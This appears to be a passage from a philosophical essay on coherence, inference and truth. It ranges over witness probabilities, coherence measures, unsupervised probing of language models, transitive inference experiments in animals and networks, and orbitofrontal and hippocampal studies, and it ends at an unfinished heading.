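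But epistemic dependence is hard to use as a test. In another of Siegel's examples, someone concludes that a pepperoni pizza is yucky partly because it tastes too salty, and the conclusion would weaken if the next bites were less salty. An association between salt and disgust would weaken in the same circumstances. We can call the saltiness a poor reason for the conclusion, and not just its cause, only if we have already decided that the person was responding to it as a reason.

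Siegel also sets aside any inferences from states of early vision that can't justify beliefs, because such inferences don't reflect well or badly on the person. This is sensible in a theory of how people reason, but anyone applying the theory to a nerve cell or an artificial network must show that its states can be justified or unjustified, and not only true or false. A thermometer reading, for example, can be inaccurate, but it can't be justified or unjustified.

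## Does coherence show that a system reasons, or that it is right?

A table of sums can be right without reasoning, and someone who reasons carefully from false premises can end up wrong. So coherence might be good evidence that a system is right but poor evidence that it reasons, or the other way round. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether coherence is evidence of truth, often using the example of witnesses who agree.

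### Ten suspects

Suppose one of ten suspects committed a robbery, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the right person with probability 0.6. Otherwise she names one of the other nine at random, so she names any particular innocent suspect with probability 0.4 ÷ 9, or about 0.044.

If she names John, the odds that he is guilty rise by a factor of 13.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.044), from 1:9 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. If a second witness independently names John too, the odds rise by the same factor again, to about 20:1, or 95%.

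C. I. Lewis, whose definition of coherence Kiefer could borrow, explained why agreement between witnesses is such strong evidence. Mistaken witnesses could tell many different false stories, so they seldom tell the same one. With only two suspects, there is just one wrong answer, so agreement between the same two witnesses would make John only 69% likely to be guilty.

If the second witness copies the first, the probability that it was John stays at 60%. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, it rises to 70%. If both witnesses guess, it stays at 10%. If each is right only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, their agreement lowers it to about 2%. Agreement between independent witnesses raises the probability only when the witnesses already have some credibility individually.

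BonJour disagreed with that last point, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth, even if their reports had no credibility to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved him wrong, given the usual definition of independence. (Olsson wrote the entry, so he is describing his own dispute.) On that definition, once we know whether John is guilty, learning what one witness reported doesn't help us predict what the other will say. A report with no credibility multiplies the odds of guilt by 1, so two such reports together also leave the odds unchanged.

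But witnesses may not be independent in this sense even if they never speak to each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both always tell the truth and a 90% chance that both always lie, each picking an innocent suspect at random. One report naming John is useless, because it leaves his chance of being guilty at 10%. But truthful witnesses always agree, while liars agree only one time in nine, so when both name John, there is a 50% chance that they are truthful and he is guilty.

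Huemer now has doubts about his own proof, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he points out that it assumed conditional independence. Cases like the two possible liars give BonJour part of what he wanted, but they still require some initial trust, since we had to allow a 10% chance that the pair was truthful. We also had to assume that liars don't coordinate. If they had agreed on a name beforehand, John's probability would still be 10%.

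### A penguin in the pet shop

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely that all of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly, two claims that fit together badly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true.

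Suppose Tweety lives in a shop with 50 hamsters, 48 birds that fly, one ostrich and one penguin. Two of the 100 animals fit Jane's and Carl's claims, but only one fits all three. Adding Rick's claim makes the set more coherent but halves its probability, from 2% to 1%.

By this standard, however, learning almost anything leaves us worse off, because adding a belief can never make a whole set more probable and usually makes it less so. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that we must also take into account that people made these reports. Suppose each person would make their report with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both claims are true is 7.5%. After Rick's report as well, the probability that all three are true is about 14%, so the more coherent set is now more probable even though it is larger.

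In *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), Merricks accepted Klein and Warfield's proof but still defended coherentism. Cross argued in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) that the proof doesn't count against BonJour's theory. Both seem right to separate the arithmetic from the conclusion Klein and Warfield drew from it.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

After this exchange, it was still possible that more coherence means a higher probability of truth, all else being equal. To test that claim, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives 1 if two witnesses both name John, and 1/3 if one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary". Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would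 be if the claims were independent. It gives 10 and 2.5 in the same two cases.

Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. Both proofs assume that the claims come from independent witnesses with some credibility, which should favour coherence. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.

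Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets of claims whose order depends on how reliable the witnesses are. The table gives an invented example with three claims in each set. Weak witnesses are twice as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false, and strong witnesses are ten times as likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three true | 10% | 10% |
| Before the reports: exactly one false | 30% | 10% |
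| Before the reports: exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| Before the reports: all three false | 60% | 0% |
| All three true, given weak witnesses | 31% | 29% |
| All three true, given strong witnesses | 77% | 85% |

A measure that depends only on the claims has to rank the sets the same way whoever the witnesses are. Ranking A higher is wrong when the witnesses are strong, and ranking B higher is wrong when they are weak.

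Olsson's proof requires only two witnesses who make the same claim, but it allows their reliability to be uncertain. Suppose each witness either knows who did it or guesses among all the suspects, and both name John. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, John is 93% likely to be guilty when there are ten suspects and 90% likely when there are two. If each has a 10% chance, the figures are 33% and 60%. With ten suspects, the witnesses are less likely to agree by chance, but John is also less likely to be guilty before they testify. Their reliability determines which effect is larger. A coherence measure can avoid this problem only by giving every case of complete agreement the same score, as the first measure does.

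Critics have disputed the assumptions. Huemer rejects this definition of independence and also doubts that coherence depends only on the claims. Others want to hold more factors equal when comparing two sets of claims, but Stefan Schubert has warned that enough such conditions would make coherence track truth by definition. Staffan Angere used computer simulations and found that, for almost every coherence measure in the literature, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases.

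Angere's result is probably the most useful for someone studying a real system, because the theorems show that every measure has exceptions but not how common they are. We still can't tell from coherence alone whether a system's beliefs are true, because we also need to know where its information came from and whether its sources make the same mistakes.

### The author who expects a mistake

Incoherence might be a sure sign that something has gone wrong, even if coherence doesn't guarantee truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that some philosophers who aren't coherentists still hold that incoherent beliefs are unjustified. The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, is a problem for this view.

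A historian writes a book containing 300 claims. She has checked each one carefully and is 99% sure of it. In the preface, she writes that the book no doubt contains mistakes. She should expect about three, and if mistakes are independent, the probability that there are none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So she has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one of them is false, even though these 301 beliefs can't all be true.

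Harman's answer to the lottery paradox doesn't work well for the historian. He said a person has no ground for believing that any particular ticket will lose, but the historian has spent years finding grounds for each claim. If she had to give up all 300 claims to be consistent, nobody could believe what they read in a well-researched book. If she gave up the preface instead, she would be overconfident. It seems better to leave her beliefs inconsistent.

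Her degrees of belief have no such problem. She can be 99% sure of each claim and 5% sure of all of them together without breaking any axiom of probability. Perhaps a rational system needs coherent probabilities even if it doesn't need consistent beliefs. Frank Ramsey gave a well-known argument for this. The forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

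Ramsey's argument shows that someone with incoherent probabilities can be led to accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but perfect coherence is too strict a requirement. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. If we extend this to mathematics, anyone who thinks there is a 30% chance that 8,633 is prime is incoherent, because it is 89 × 97. Yet 30% is a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't had time to try the divisions. A strict test of coherence would therefore produce false negatives among people who reason well.

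Coherent probabilities can be badly wrong. A forecaster might give rain a 1% chance and no rain a 99% chance on every day of the monsoon. No set of bets at those odds guarantees her a loss, but in practice she will lose a lot of money if she bets at them.

### Coherence without working anything out

Someone could copy the wet-streets network's probabilities into a table, along with every answer that follows from them. The table would be perfectly coherent without deriving anything, though whoever calculated the figures may have reasoned.

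This table isn't quite a counterexample to Kiefer, because he counts a process as inference if it makes representations more coherent, and the table only stores them. A harder case is a simple spreadsheet that divides the forecaster's 70% and 50% by their total, giving 58% and 42%. Its output is more coherent than its input, and it preserves truth, since accurate figures already add up to 100% and dividing by the total doesn't change them. Kiefer could call this a very simple inference or deny that the spreadsheet's states represent the weather. Either way, the spreadsheet has both marks, though it has no information about rain beyond the forecaster's figures.

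Reasoning can also make someone's view less coherent, at least for a while. An auditor adds up a company's records and works out that it has sold more bicycles than it ever bought or made. She has reasoned well, but she now accepts a set of figures that she knows can't all be right.

Changing the prior is again more informative. If someone changes the stored table's entry for rain from 20% to 50% and leaves the other entries alone, the table is no longer coherent. In the settling network, changing the rain unit's bias also changes the other probabilities to match.

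### Looking for truth inside a language model

Several research groups have used coherence to find out what a language model has learned, even when its answers are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. They wrote each yes-or-no question in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For each version, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers its internal units take while it processes the text. To remove the effect of the final word, they subtracted the average activations for all the "yes" versions from those for each "yes" version, and did the same for "no".

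Next, they looked for a direction in these activations, which is a weighted sum of the numbers. The sigmoid function turns this sum into a value between 0 and 1, and they hoped that this value would be the probability that the text is true. Their procedure had no correct answers to learn from. It adjusted the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

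The first term is zero when the two values sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Assigning 0.5 to every text is coherent but useless. It makes the first term zero, but the second term adds a loss of 0.25. Assigning 0 to every text makes the second term zero, but the first term adds a loss of 1. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total loss of 0.0025.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the questions. For the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a similar probe that learned from correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions into the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but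 the method's accuracy on that model didn't fall.

The loss stays the same if we swap true and false throughout, so we can't tell from coherence which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose without using the answers. The researchers searched for a coherent direction, so finding one doesn't show that the model itself keeps its beliefs coherent.

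Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, one could assign 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question that contains the letter z, and do the reverse for all other questions. Every pair would sum to one and every value would be confident, so the loss would be zero, even though the values have nothing to do with truth.

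The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model's activations contain such a direction or that the search would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method found her opinion instead of the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in this experiment the method may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

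Philosophers had already raised this problem for coherentism as the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that language models probably contain many such sets, because a model that predicts text from the internet does better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set could be consistent, so more consistency tests might not pick out the model's own beliefs. Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) by correcting for differences between clusters of activations, but they accept that the most prominent feature that remains after this correction may not be knowledge.

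### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, labels a collection of claims as true or false and gives the whole set of labels a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistent pairs

The method measures mutual predictability by showing the model all the labels except one and recording the log of the probability it gives to the missing label, then adding up the results for every label. The number α sets how much weight this total gets relative to inconsistency. Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. A model that is shown "true" beside one of them will give a high probability to "true" beside the other.

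The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, as in simulated annealing. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of contrast-consistent search and of models trained on labels from people or answer keys.

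| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Labels from people or answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53% | 68% | 66% |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, and mutual predictability seems to account for most of them. Without the consistency check, accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions. The check was essential for comparing replies, however, because without it the search nearly always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels very predictable but useless.

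Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method couldn't do. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems involved the sun.

The search is still more plausibly an example of inference than a stored table is. It revises each label based on the others, much as Hinton and Sejnowski's network updates its units, and a different set of labels can lead it to a different conclusion. On Kiefer's account, the model and the search program together could count as inferring, even about the poems. They would be reasoning towards a coherent view of what makes a poem good, though one that differs from the researchers' view.

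### Where the right answers come from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain how a model can become more accurate without outside help. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the model assigns to the whole set. They argue that the correct information is already in the expectations the model formed in its original training, and that the search for coherence brings it out. As in Lewis's point about witnesses, coherence adds to credibility that is already there.

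Their definition does not measure mutual support, however. If two questions were unrelated, the most coherent pair of answers by that definition would be the most probable answer to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects joint probability as a measure of coherence for a related reason. Joint probability gives the same score to two witnesses who both name John as to two who say "John or James" and "John or Mary", although only the first pair agree completely.

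Qiu and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy for a method that combines coherence with some correct answers. The minimum depends on how improbable the right answers are under the model. If describing all the right answers takes 100 bits using the model's probabilities, their formula shows that 1,000 correct answers guarantee an accuracy of only about 36%, with 95% confidence, and 10,000 guarantee about 80%. Real accuracy may be much higher. For the case with no correct answers to start from, they offer only a conjecture about when the method will work.

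In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's expectations conflict with the truth. Their methods included contrast-consistent search and a variant of internal coherence maximisation that needs less computation, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered their accuracy by less than 5 points.

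Canavan and colleagues also used statements from a fact-checking website and asked whether each was factually correct. The labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, except with some methods that combined many probes. When they mixed maths problems with claims about political values, which have no agreed right answer, the methods' confidence was about as high for the political claims as for the maths.

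These experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and didn't include internal coherence maximisation itself, so newer models and the full method might do better. But a thousand labels from one model shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because the same bias may affect all of them. If the model labels statements by their political slant rather than their truth, the labels may still fit together very well. Canavan and colleagues warn that people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, and such a failure could then go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

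## How do experiments separate inference from association in brains and animals?

Researchers can control what a rat or a student learns during an experiment, whereas they can seldom control what a finished language model has already learned. They can teach the subject some things, leave out others, and see what it does with a combination it has never encountered.

### An untrained combination

Suppose a player has to guess where coins have sunk in a pond. She has learned that they land around a certain spot, with a variance of 4. The splashes give her a second clue, with a variance of 1. As with the distance of the cup, the best guess lies between the two, and the variances determine how close it is to the splashes:

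weight on the cue = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the cue)

The weight is 0.8, so if the splashes are 10 cm from the usual spot, she should guess 8 cm. If wind scatters the splashes and raises their variance to 4, the weight should fall to 0.5. She should then guess 5 cm on the first windy throw. A player who had learned by trial and error to go 80% of the way would still guess 8 cm until feedback corrected her.

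Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed tests of this kind, which psychologists call tests of Bayesian transfer. They argued that near-ideal performance is only weak evidence of Bayesian inference, and described a process that combines cues almost perfectly but works very differently. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, explain that a learner could instead build a separate lookup table for each pairing of prior and cue.

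Kiryakova and colleagues asked 26 people to find a hidden octopus on a screen. One of the two octopuses roamed more widely than the other, and a cloud of eight dots hinted at the current one's position. After 900 trials, a new, more scattered kind of cloud appeared. For the roaming octopus, the ideal weight on the dots was 0.85 for the most scattered of the familiar clouds and 0.58 for the new one. People put less weight on the new cloud, but the drop was small enough to be chance (p = 0.10). They saw the octopus's true position after every guess, so a table-builder should have lowered the weight with practice, but they didn't do that either.

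In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new people that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area and the other moves about. This time people gave the new cloud reliably less weight than the familiar one, though still far more than the ideal. The remark about the octopuses changed how people treated the dots, even though it shouldn't affect a stored link between dots and guesses. But people still got feedback on every trial, so some may have learned quickly from the first few new clouds.

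People in these experiments usually trust the dots too much, which makes their failures hard to interpret. Suppose our player believes the coins have a variance of 9 instead of 4. Her weight on the splashes will be 0.9 in calm weather and 0.69 in the wind. Both weights are wrong, but they follow correctly from her mistaken belief. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, therefore divided the change in each person's weight by the change that person's own estimates predict. The player who goes from 0.9 to 0.69 scores 1, and one who stays at 0.9 scores 0. This tests Kiefer's defence of people who seem to reason badly well, because a single misrepresentation now has to explain both weights.

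Lin and colleagues used a version of the coin game. In their first experiment, 96 people learned two of the four pairings of two priors with two cues, then met a new pairing without seeing where the coins had landed. They made about half of the adjustment they should have made, with an average score of 0.59 for those who learned the priors one after the other and 0.46 for those who learned them together. The result was similar when 159 other people did the same, with median scores of 0.52 and 0.50.

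The second experiment used one prior and a cue that was new to the player. The median score was 0.85 when the new cue's scatter lay between those of two familiar cues, and 0.35 when the new cue was more scattered than either. A repeat gave 0.84 and 0.40. A player who had learned the variance of the prior and applied the formula should have done equally well in both cases. But the difference between the groups was statistically reliable only in the larger repeat, and scores varied a great deal between players. Scores are also unstable when a player relies almost entirely on the dots, as many did in this experiment.

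A Bayesian model nevertheless fitted the data better than three alternatives, in which the player uses only the dots, learns a straight-line relation between scatter and weight, or consults remembered examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may have learned a direct mapping from what they see to an approximate Bayesian answer, and that this mapping works only near the cases they have practised. If so, they resemble the Helmholtz machine, whose single pass also works only for the kinds of change its training covered.

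### A network that transfers

Ordinary artificial neural networks can pass the transfer test. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained such networks on nine tasks from perception research, using only the right answers as feedback, never probabilities. In one test, a network was trained on 50 examples in which two cues were equally reliable, then tested on combining cues when one was up to five times as reliable as the other. Its typical error was 10.9% larger than an ideal observer's, and it gave the more reliable cue roughly the right amount of extra weight.

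The network in Orhan and Ma's simulation succeeded partly because its input cells fire more when a cue is more reliable. If the first cue produces 25 spikes and the second 5, a network that simply pools the spikes gives the first cue the correct weight of 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, even if it was never trained on unequal cues. Orhan and Ma attribute the success to the fact that the right answer stays the same when both cues become more reliable together, and to the effect of the network's design on its behavior outside its training.

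The network gives sensible answers to cases that nobody entered, so it doesn't seem to be a lookup table. It is more like the mechanical adder, which applies one procedure throughout its range. Kiefer could call what the network does inference, provided the spikes represent positions. Someone who thinks inference requires a prior and a likelihood that the system can use separately will be less convinced, because Orhan and Ma varied only the reliability of the cues.

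They also tested whether other circuits could use the network's uncertainty. They froze its middle layer, attached it to a new network with a third cue, and trained only the new parts. The combination came close to the ideal, which it could do only if the frozen layer had kept information about how uncertain the first two cues were. However, the new parts learned to extract that information during training, so the result doesn't show that the original network used it.

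### Does B beat D?

The untrained combination can also be a pair of pictures. In a transitive inference experiment, an animal learns by reward that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. The experimenter then shows it B and D together for the first time. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that the experiment uses five items because, with only three, A always wins and C never does, so the animal can pick A without considering B. With five, B and D are each the right choice in half of the training trials in which they appear.

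An animal that only counts rewards should therefore choose between B and D at random, but animals generally choose B. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports that squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children in the first such study of animals, and that at least 20 species have some form of the ability.

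Associative theorists answer with value transfer. B appears beside A, which is always rewarded, and gains some of A's value. If a tenth transfers, B's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. D appears beside C, which is worth 0.5, so D's value rises only to 0.55.

To test this and similar theories, Lazareva and Wasserman gave pigeons hundreds of extra trials with D and E, as Jensen and colleagues report. If a pigeon has 100 trials with each pair and then 300 more with D and E, D has been the right choice in 400 of its 500 appearances, or 80%, while B is still at 50%. The associative models they simulated either chose at random or began with a heavy bias towards D, but the pigeons went on choosing B.

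Jensen and colleagues put the extra trials first and used a list of seven pictures, A to G. Three macaques saw only F and G for 40 trials and learned to pick F about 90% of the time. When F then appeared with a picture they had never seen, they chose F less than half the time, although it had always brought a reward. Jensen and colleagues take this as evidence that the monkeys had a representation of the task that went beyond particular pictures. In contrast, 33 students chose F about 80% of the time at first and quickly corrected themselves.

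The monkeys' first choices seem to be weak evidence of transitive inference. Each monkey did the task between 20 and 76 times with fresh pictures, and every time the pictures introduced after the opening block beat both F and G. A monkey could have learned that newly introduced pictures win, which is an association with novelty. The students weren't reasoning badly either, because they knew that F beats G but nothing about the new pictures, so they had no premises yet that implied F would lose.

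### The right answer from a simple rule

Lazareva and Wasserman ruled out certain associative models, but other associative models can prefer B. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) proved in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that a broad range of simple learning rules produce correct choices between items that were never paired in training. The simplest case is a learner that gives each item a score and picks the item with the higher score.

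Suppose all the scores start at 0 and the learner adjusts them to make each winner's score exceed the loser's by 1. After a round of the four training pairs, it adds a quarter of each remaining error to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| After two rounds | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
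| After many rounds | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the first round, B's loss to A cancels its win over C. By the second round, A already has a higher score than B, so losing to A is less surprising and lowers B's score less than beating C raises it. D's win over E is also expected, so it raises D's score less than losing to C lowers it. B's score therefore rises above D's, although the two have won equally often. The learner never compares B and D in training and has no rule about transitivity.

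Lazareva and Wasserman's extra trials don't disrupt this learner either. Once the scores have settled, D exceeds E by exactly 1, so there is no error left and more trials change nothing. If the learner sees only F and G at the start, F's score rises to 0.5 and G's falls to −0.5, while new pictures are at 0. It will then choose F over a new picture and a new picture over G, as most of the students did. It also explains why animals usually do better with items that are further apart in the list. The gap between A and E is 4, so random variation is less likely to reverse the choice. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues, 2026) takes the same minimalist approach, using least-squares estimation.

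Simulations agree with the theory. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained 100 copies of a simple statistical classifier and 100 feedforward networks on neighbouring items only, and all of them got every new pair right. Recurrent networks, which had to remember the first picture until the second appeared, all learned the training pairs, but the number that got every new pair right ranged from 65 to 200 out of 200, depending on how the networks were set up. We therefore can't predict from perfect training performance what a network will do with B and D.

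Whether a network can rank B and D depends heavily on how it represents a pair. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, describe a range of cases. At one end, the network represents the two items separately and learns a ranking. At the other, it represents each pair as a unit and is in effect a lookup table with no entry for B and D. Most networks fall in between, and their output for a trained pair is the difference in rank plus something stored for that pair.

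Does a learner that only keeps scores infer that B beats D? It assumes, without any evidence, that the items form an order. "Beats" doesn't always produce one, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Trained on those three pairs, the learner would give all three items the same score. Its answers preserve truth only when the items are ordered.

The scores also don't store the premises separately. Suppose the experimenter reverses one pair and now teaches only that D beats C. Anyone reasoning from separate premises should lose her grounds for choosing B over D, because only C linked B to D. For the learner in the table, C falls to −1 and D rises to 0, but B stays at 1, so the learner still chooses B. This test seems more useful than showing again that a species can choose B over D, though a cautious reasoner might also keep her old opinion for a while.

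Cheng and Lippl propose a different test, in which the list contains an exception. A beats B and B beats C, but C, D and E form a loop like rock, paper and scissors, and then E beats F and F beats G. The subject passes if it learns the loop and still picks B over F. Ranking the items isn't enough, because no ranking can represent the loop, and neither is memorizing the pairs, because B and F were never paired. Networks between these two extremes can pass, but only with suitable representations and training. Picking B is a reasonable induction rather than a valid deduction, since a relation with one loop may have others. Cheng and Lippl found that the same sort of guess is usually right about which poker hands beat which.

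None of this shows that animals actually keep a score for each item. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that an associative model alone can't explain some hens' choices. For humans, *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* contrasts theories that people learn a value for each item with theories that they consult explicit memories. The standard test can't distinguish these theories, because both kinds predict that people will choose B over D.

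### A tone, a light and some food

Sensory preconditioning tests whether an animal can link two things it learned separately. A rat first hears a tone followed by a light, with no reward. Later the light comes with food, without the tone. Finally, the rat hears the tone alone. Animals often respond to the tone as if they expected food, even though a simple link between tone and food can't have formed, since the two never occurred together.

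The rat may be putting the two lessons together when it hears the tone in the final test. Another possibility is what psychologists call mediated learning. When the light came with food, it may have reminded the rat of the tone, so that the remembered tone acquired its own link with food. The rat would then have nothing left to work out at the final test. This explanation requires the light to call up the tone, even though the tone came first. A strictly one-way connection from the tone to the light, of the kind Kiefer described in his reply to Mandelbaum, wouldn't do that.

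One way to separate the explanations is to let rats learn normally and interfere with their brains only during the final test. In 2012, Jones and colleagues did this by silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The rats no longer responded to the tone as a sign of food, but they still responded to the light. If the tone had already acquired its own stored value, as the light had, we would expect both responses to survive.

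This is good evidence that the rats were not relying on a stored value for the tone, but much weaker evidence that they were inferring rather than associating. The tone might remind the rats of the light, and the light might remind them of food, through two ordinary associations in a row. To rule that out, the experimenter would need to show that the rats can use the links in a way that a chain of associations can't explain.

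### Hidden states and the orbitofrontal cortex

Rats also seem to work out things that no single cue shows them. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* describes a study in which researchers at New York University trained rats to wait for water rewards of 5 to 80 microlitres. The rewards came in low, high and mixed periods, with no signal to tell the rats which period they were in. A reward of 20 microlitres could occur in all three, but in a high period it was the smallest on offer, so giving up and trying again would probably bring more.

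A rat that has only learned the value of a 20-microlitre reward should wait equally long for it in every period. Trained rats, unlike untrained ones, waited longer in low-reward periods than in high-reward ones. But a rat could do this without knowing about hidden periods if it kept a running average of recent rewards and waited longer when the average was low.

The two strategies lead to different behaviour after a reward that reveals something about the period. Suppose a rat gets nine rewards of 40 microlitres and then one of 10. The average falls only to 37, so a rat that follows the average should barely change its behaviour. But a high period never includes a 10-microlitre reward, so a rat that knows the periods can conclude at once that it isn't in one. The researchers recorded from more than 10,000 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and found that activity changed abruptly after trials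 that signalled a change of period. Activity patterns reflected the inferred period only in the rats that used inference. Silencing the region impaired the rats' ability to update their beliefs about the period.

This study compares rats that do the same task in different ways, which is a strength because all of them hear the same sounds and drink the same water. But the researchers still had to classify the rats by their behaviour. The neural patterns can show what accompanies a strategy, but they can't show that the strategy counts as inference if the behaviour doesn't show it.

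Similar work on mice also supports a link between inference and the orbitofrontal cortex. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* reports that mice and humans both learned a strategy consistent with ideal inference about whether a site still held a reward, though humans learned it more than ten times faster. Silencing either the orbitofrontal cortex or the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, affected the mice's performance, but only silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made them go back to reacting directly to what they had just experienced. A general loss of attention or motivation wouldn't easily explain this difference.

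However, the press report goes too far in calling the orbitofrontal cortex an "inference engine". *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* compares two tasks in which the rewards attached to pictures switched. With new pictures, the monkeys learned each picture's value from experience. With familiar ones, they could infer the new values because they knew how the rewards switched. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired both. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* attributes the detailed effects of silencing it in rats to the loss of a signal about the value of outcomes, which the animals use for learning. If animals need a region for updating in general, they would also need it to update by inference, so we can't tell from the effects of damaging it which kind of updating they are using.

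### When all the rules switch at once

Seventeen people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures, did a cleaner version of the switching task. They learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each of several pictures. Every so often, without warning, the correct button changed for all the pictures at once. The Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* (2024) describes the experiment, which recorded more than 3,000 neurons.

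A person who has learned four pictures only as separate links will get each one wrong after a switch. Someone who understands that the links switch together will infer from the first mistake that all four have changed and get the other three right, as the volunteers learned to do.

When they succeeded, switching rules changed activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in roughly the same way for every picture. A brain area that can distinguish the rules from the activity for one picture can therefore distinguish them for the others. If each neuron's firing rate is one dimension, the activity for each picture under each rule is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points for the two rules came to lie on parallel planes. The researchers did not see this structure when inference failed, or in the other regions they recorded, such as the amygdala.

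A person who had memorised both sets of answers could also switch from one to the other after a single mistake. She would recall which button to press, but only after working out from her mistake which set now applied. It seems fair to call that working out an inference, and to say that the task combines it with recall.

The recordings are correlational, so the parallel planes might help produce the inference or only result from it. A more telling result is that volunteers who learned the rules from verbal instructions, rather than by trial and error, developed the same structure. Conditioning therefore isn't necessary for it, which recalls Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that beliefs, unlike associations, can change when a person is told something.

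### Is the cortex coherent when nothing is happening?

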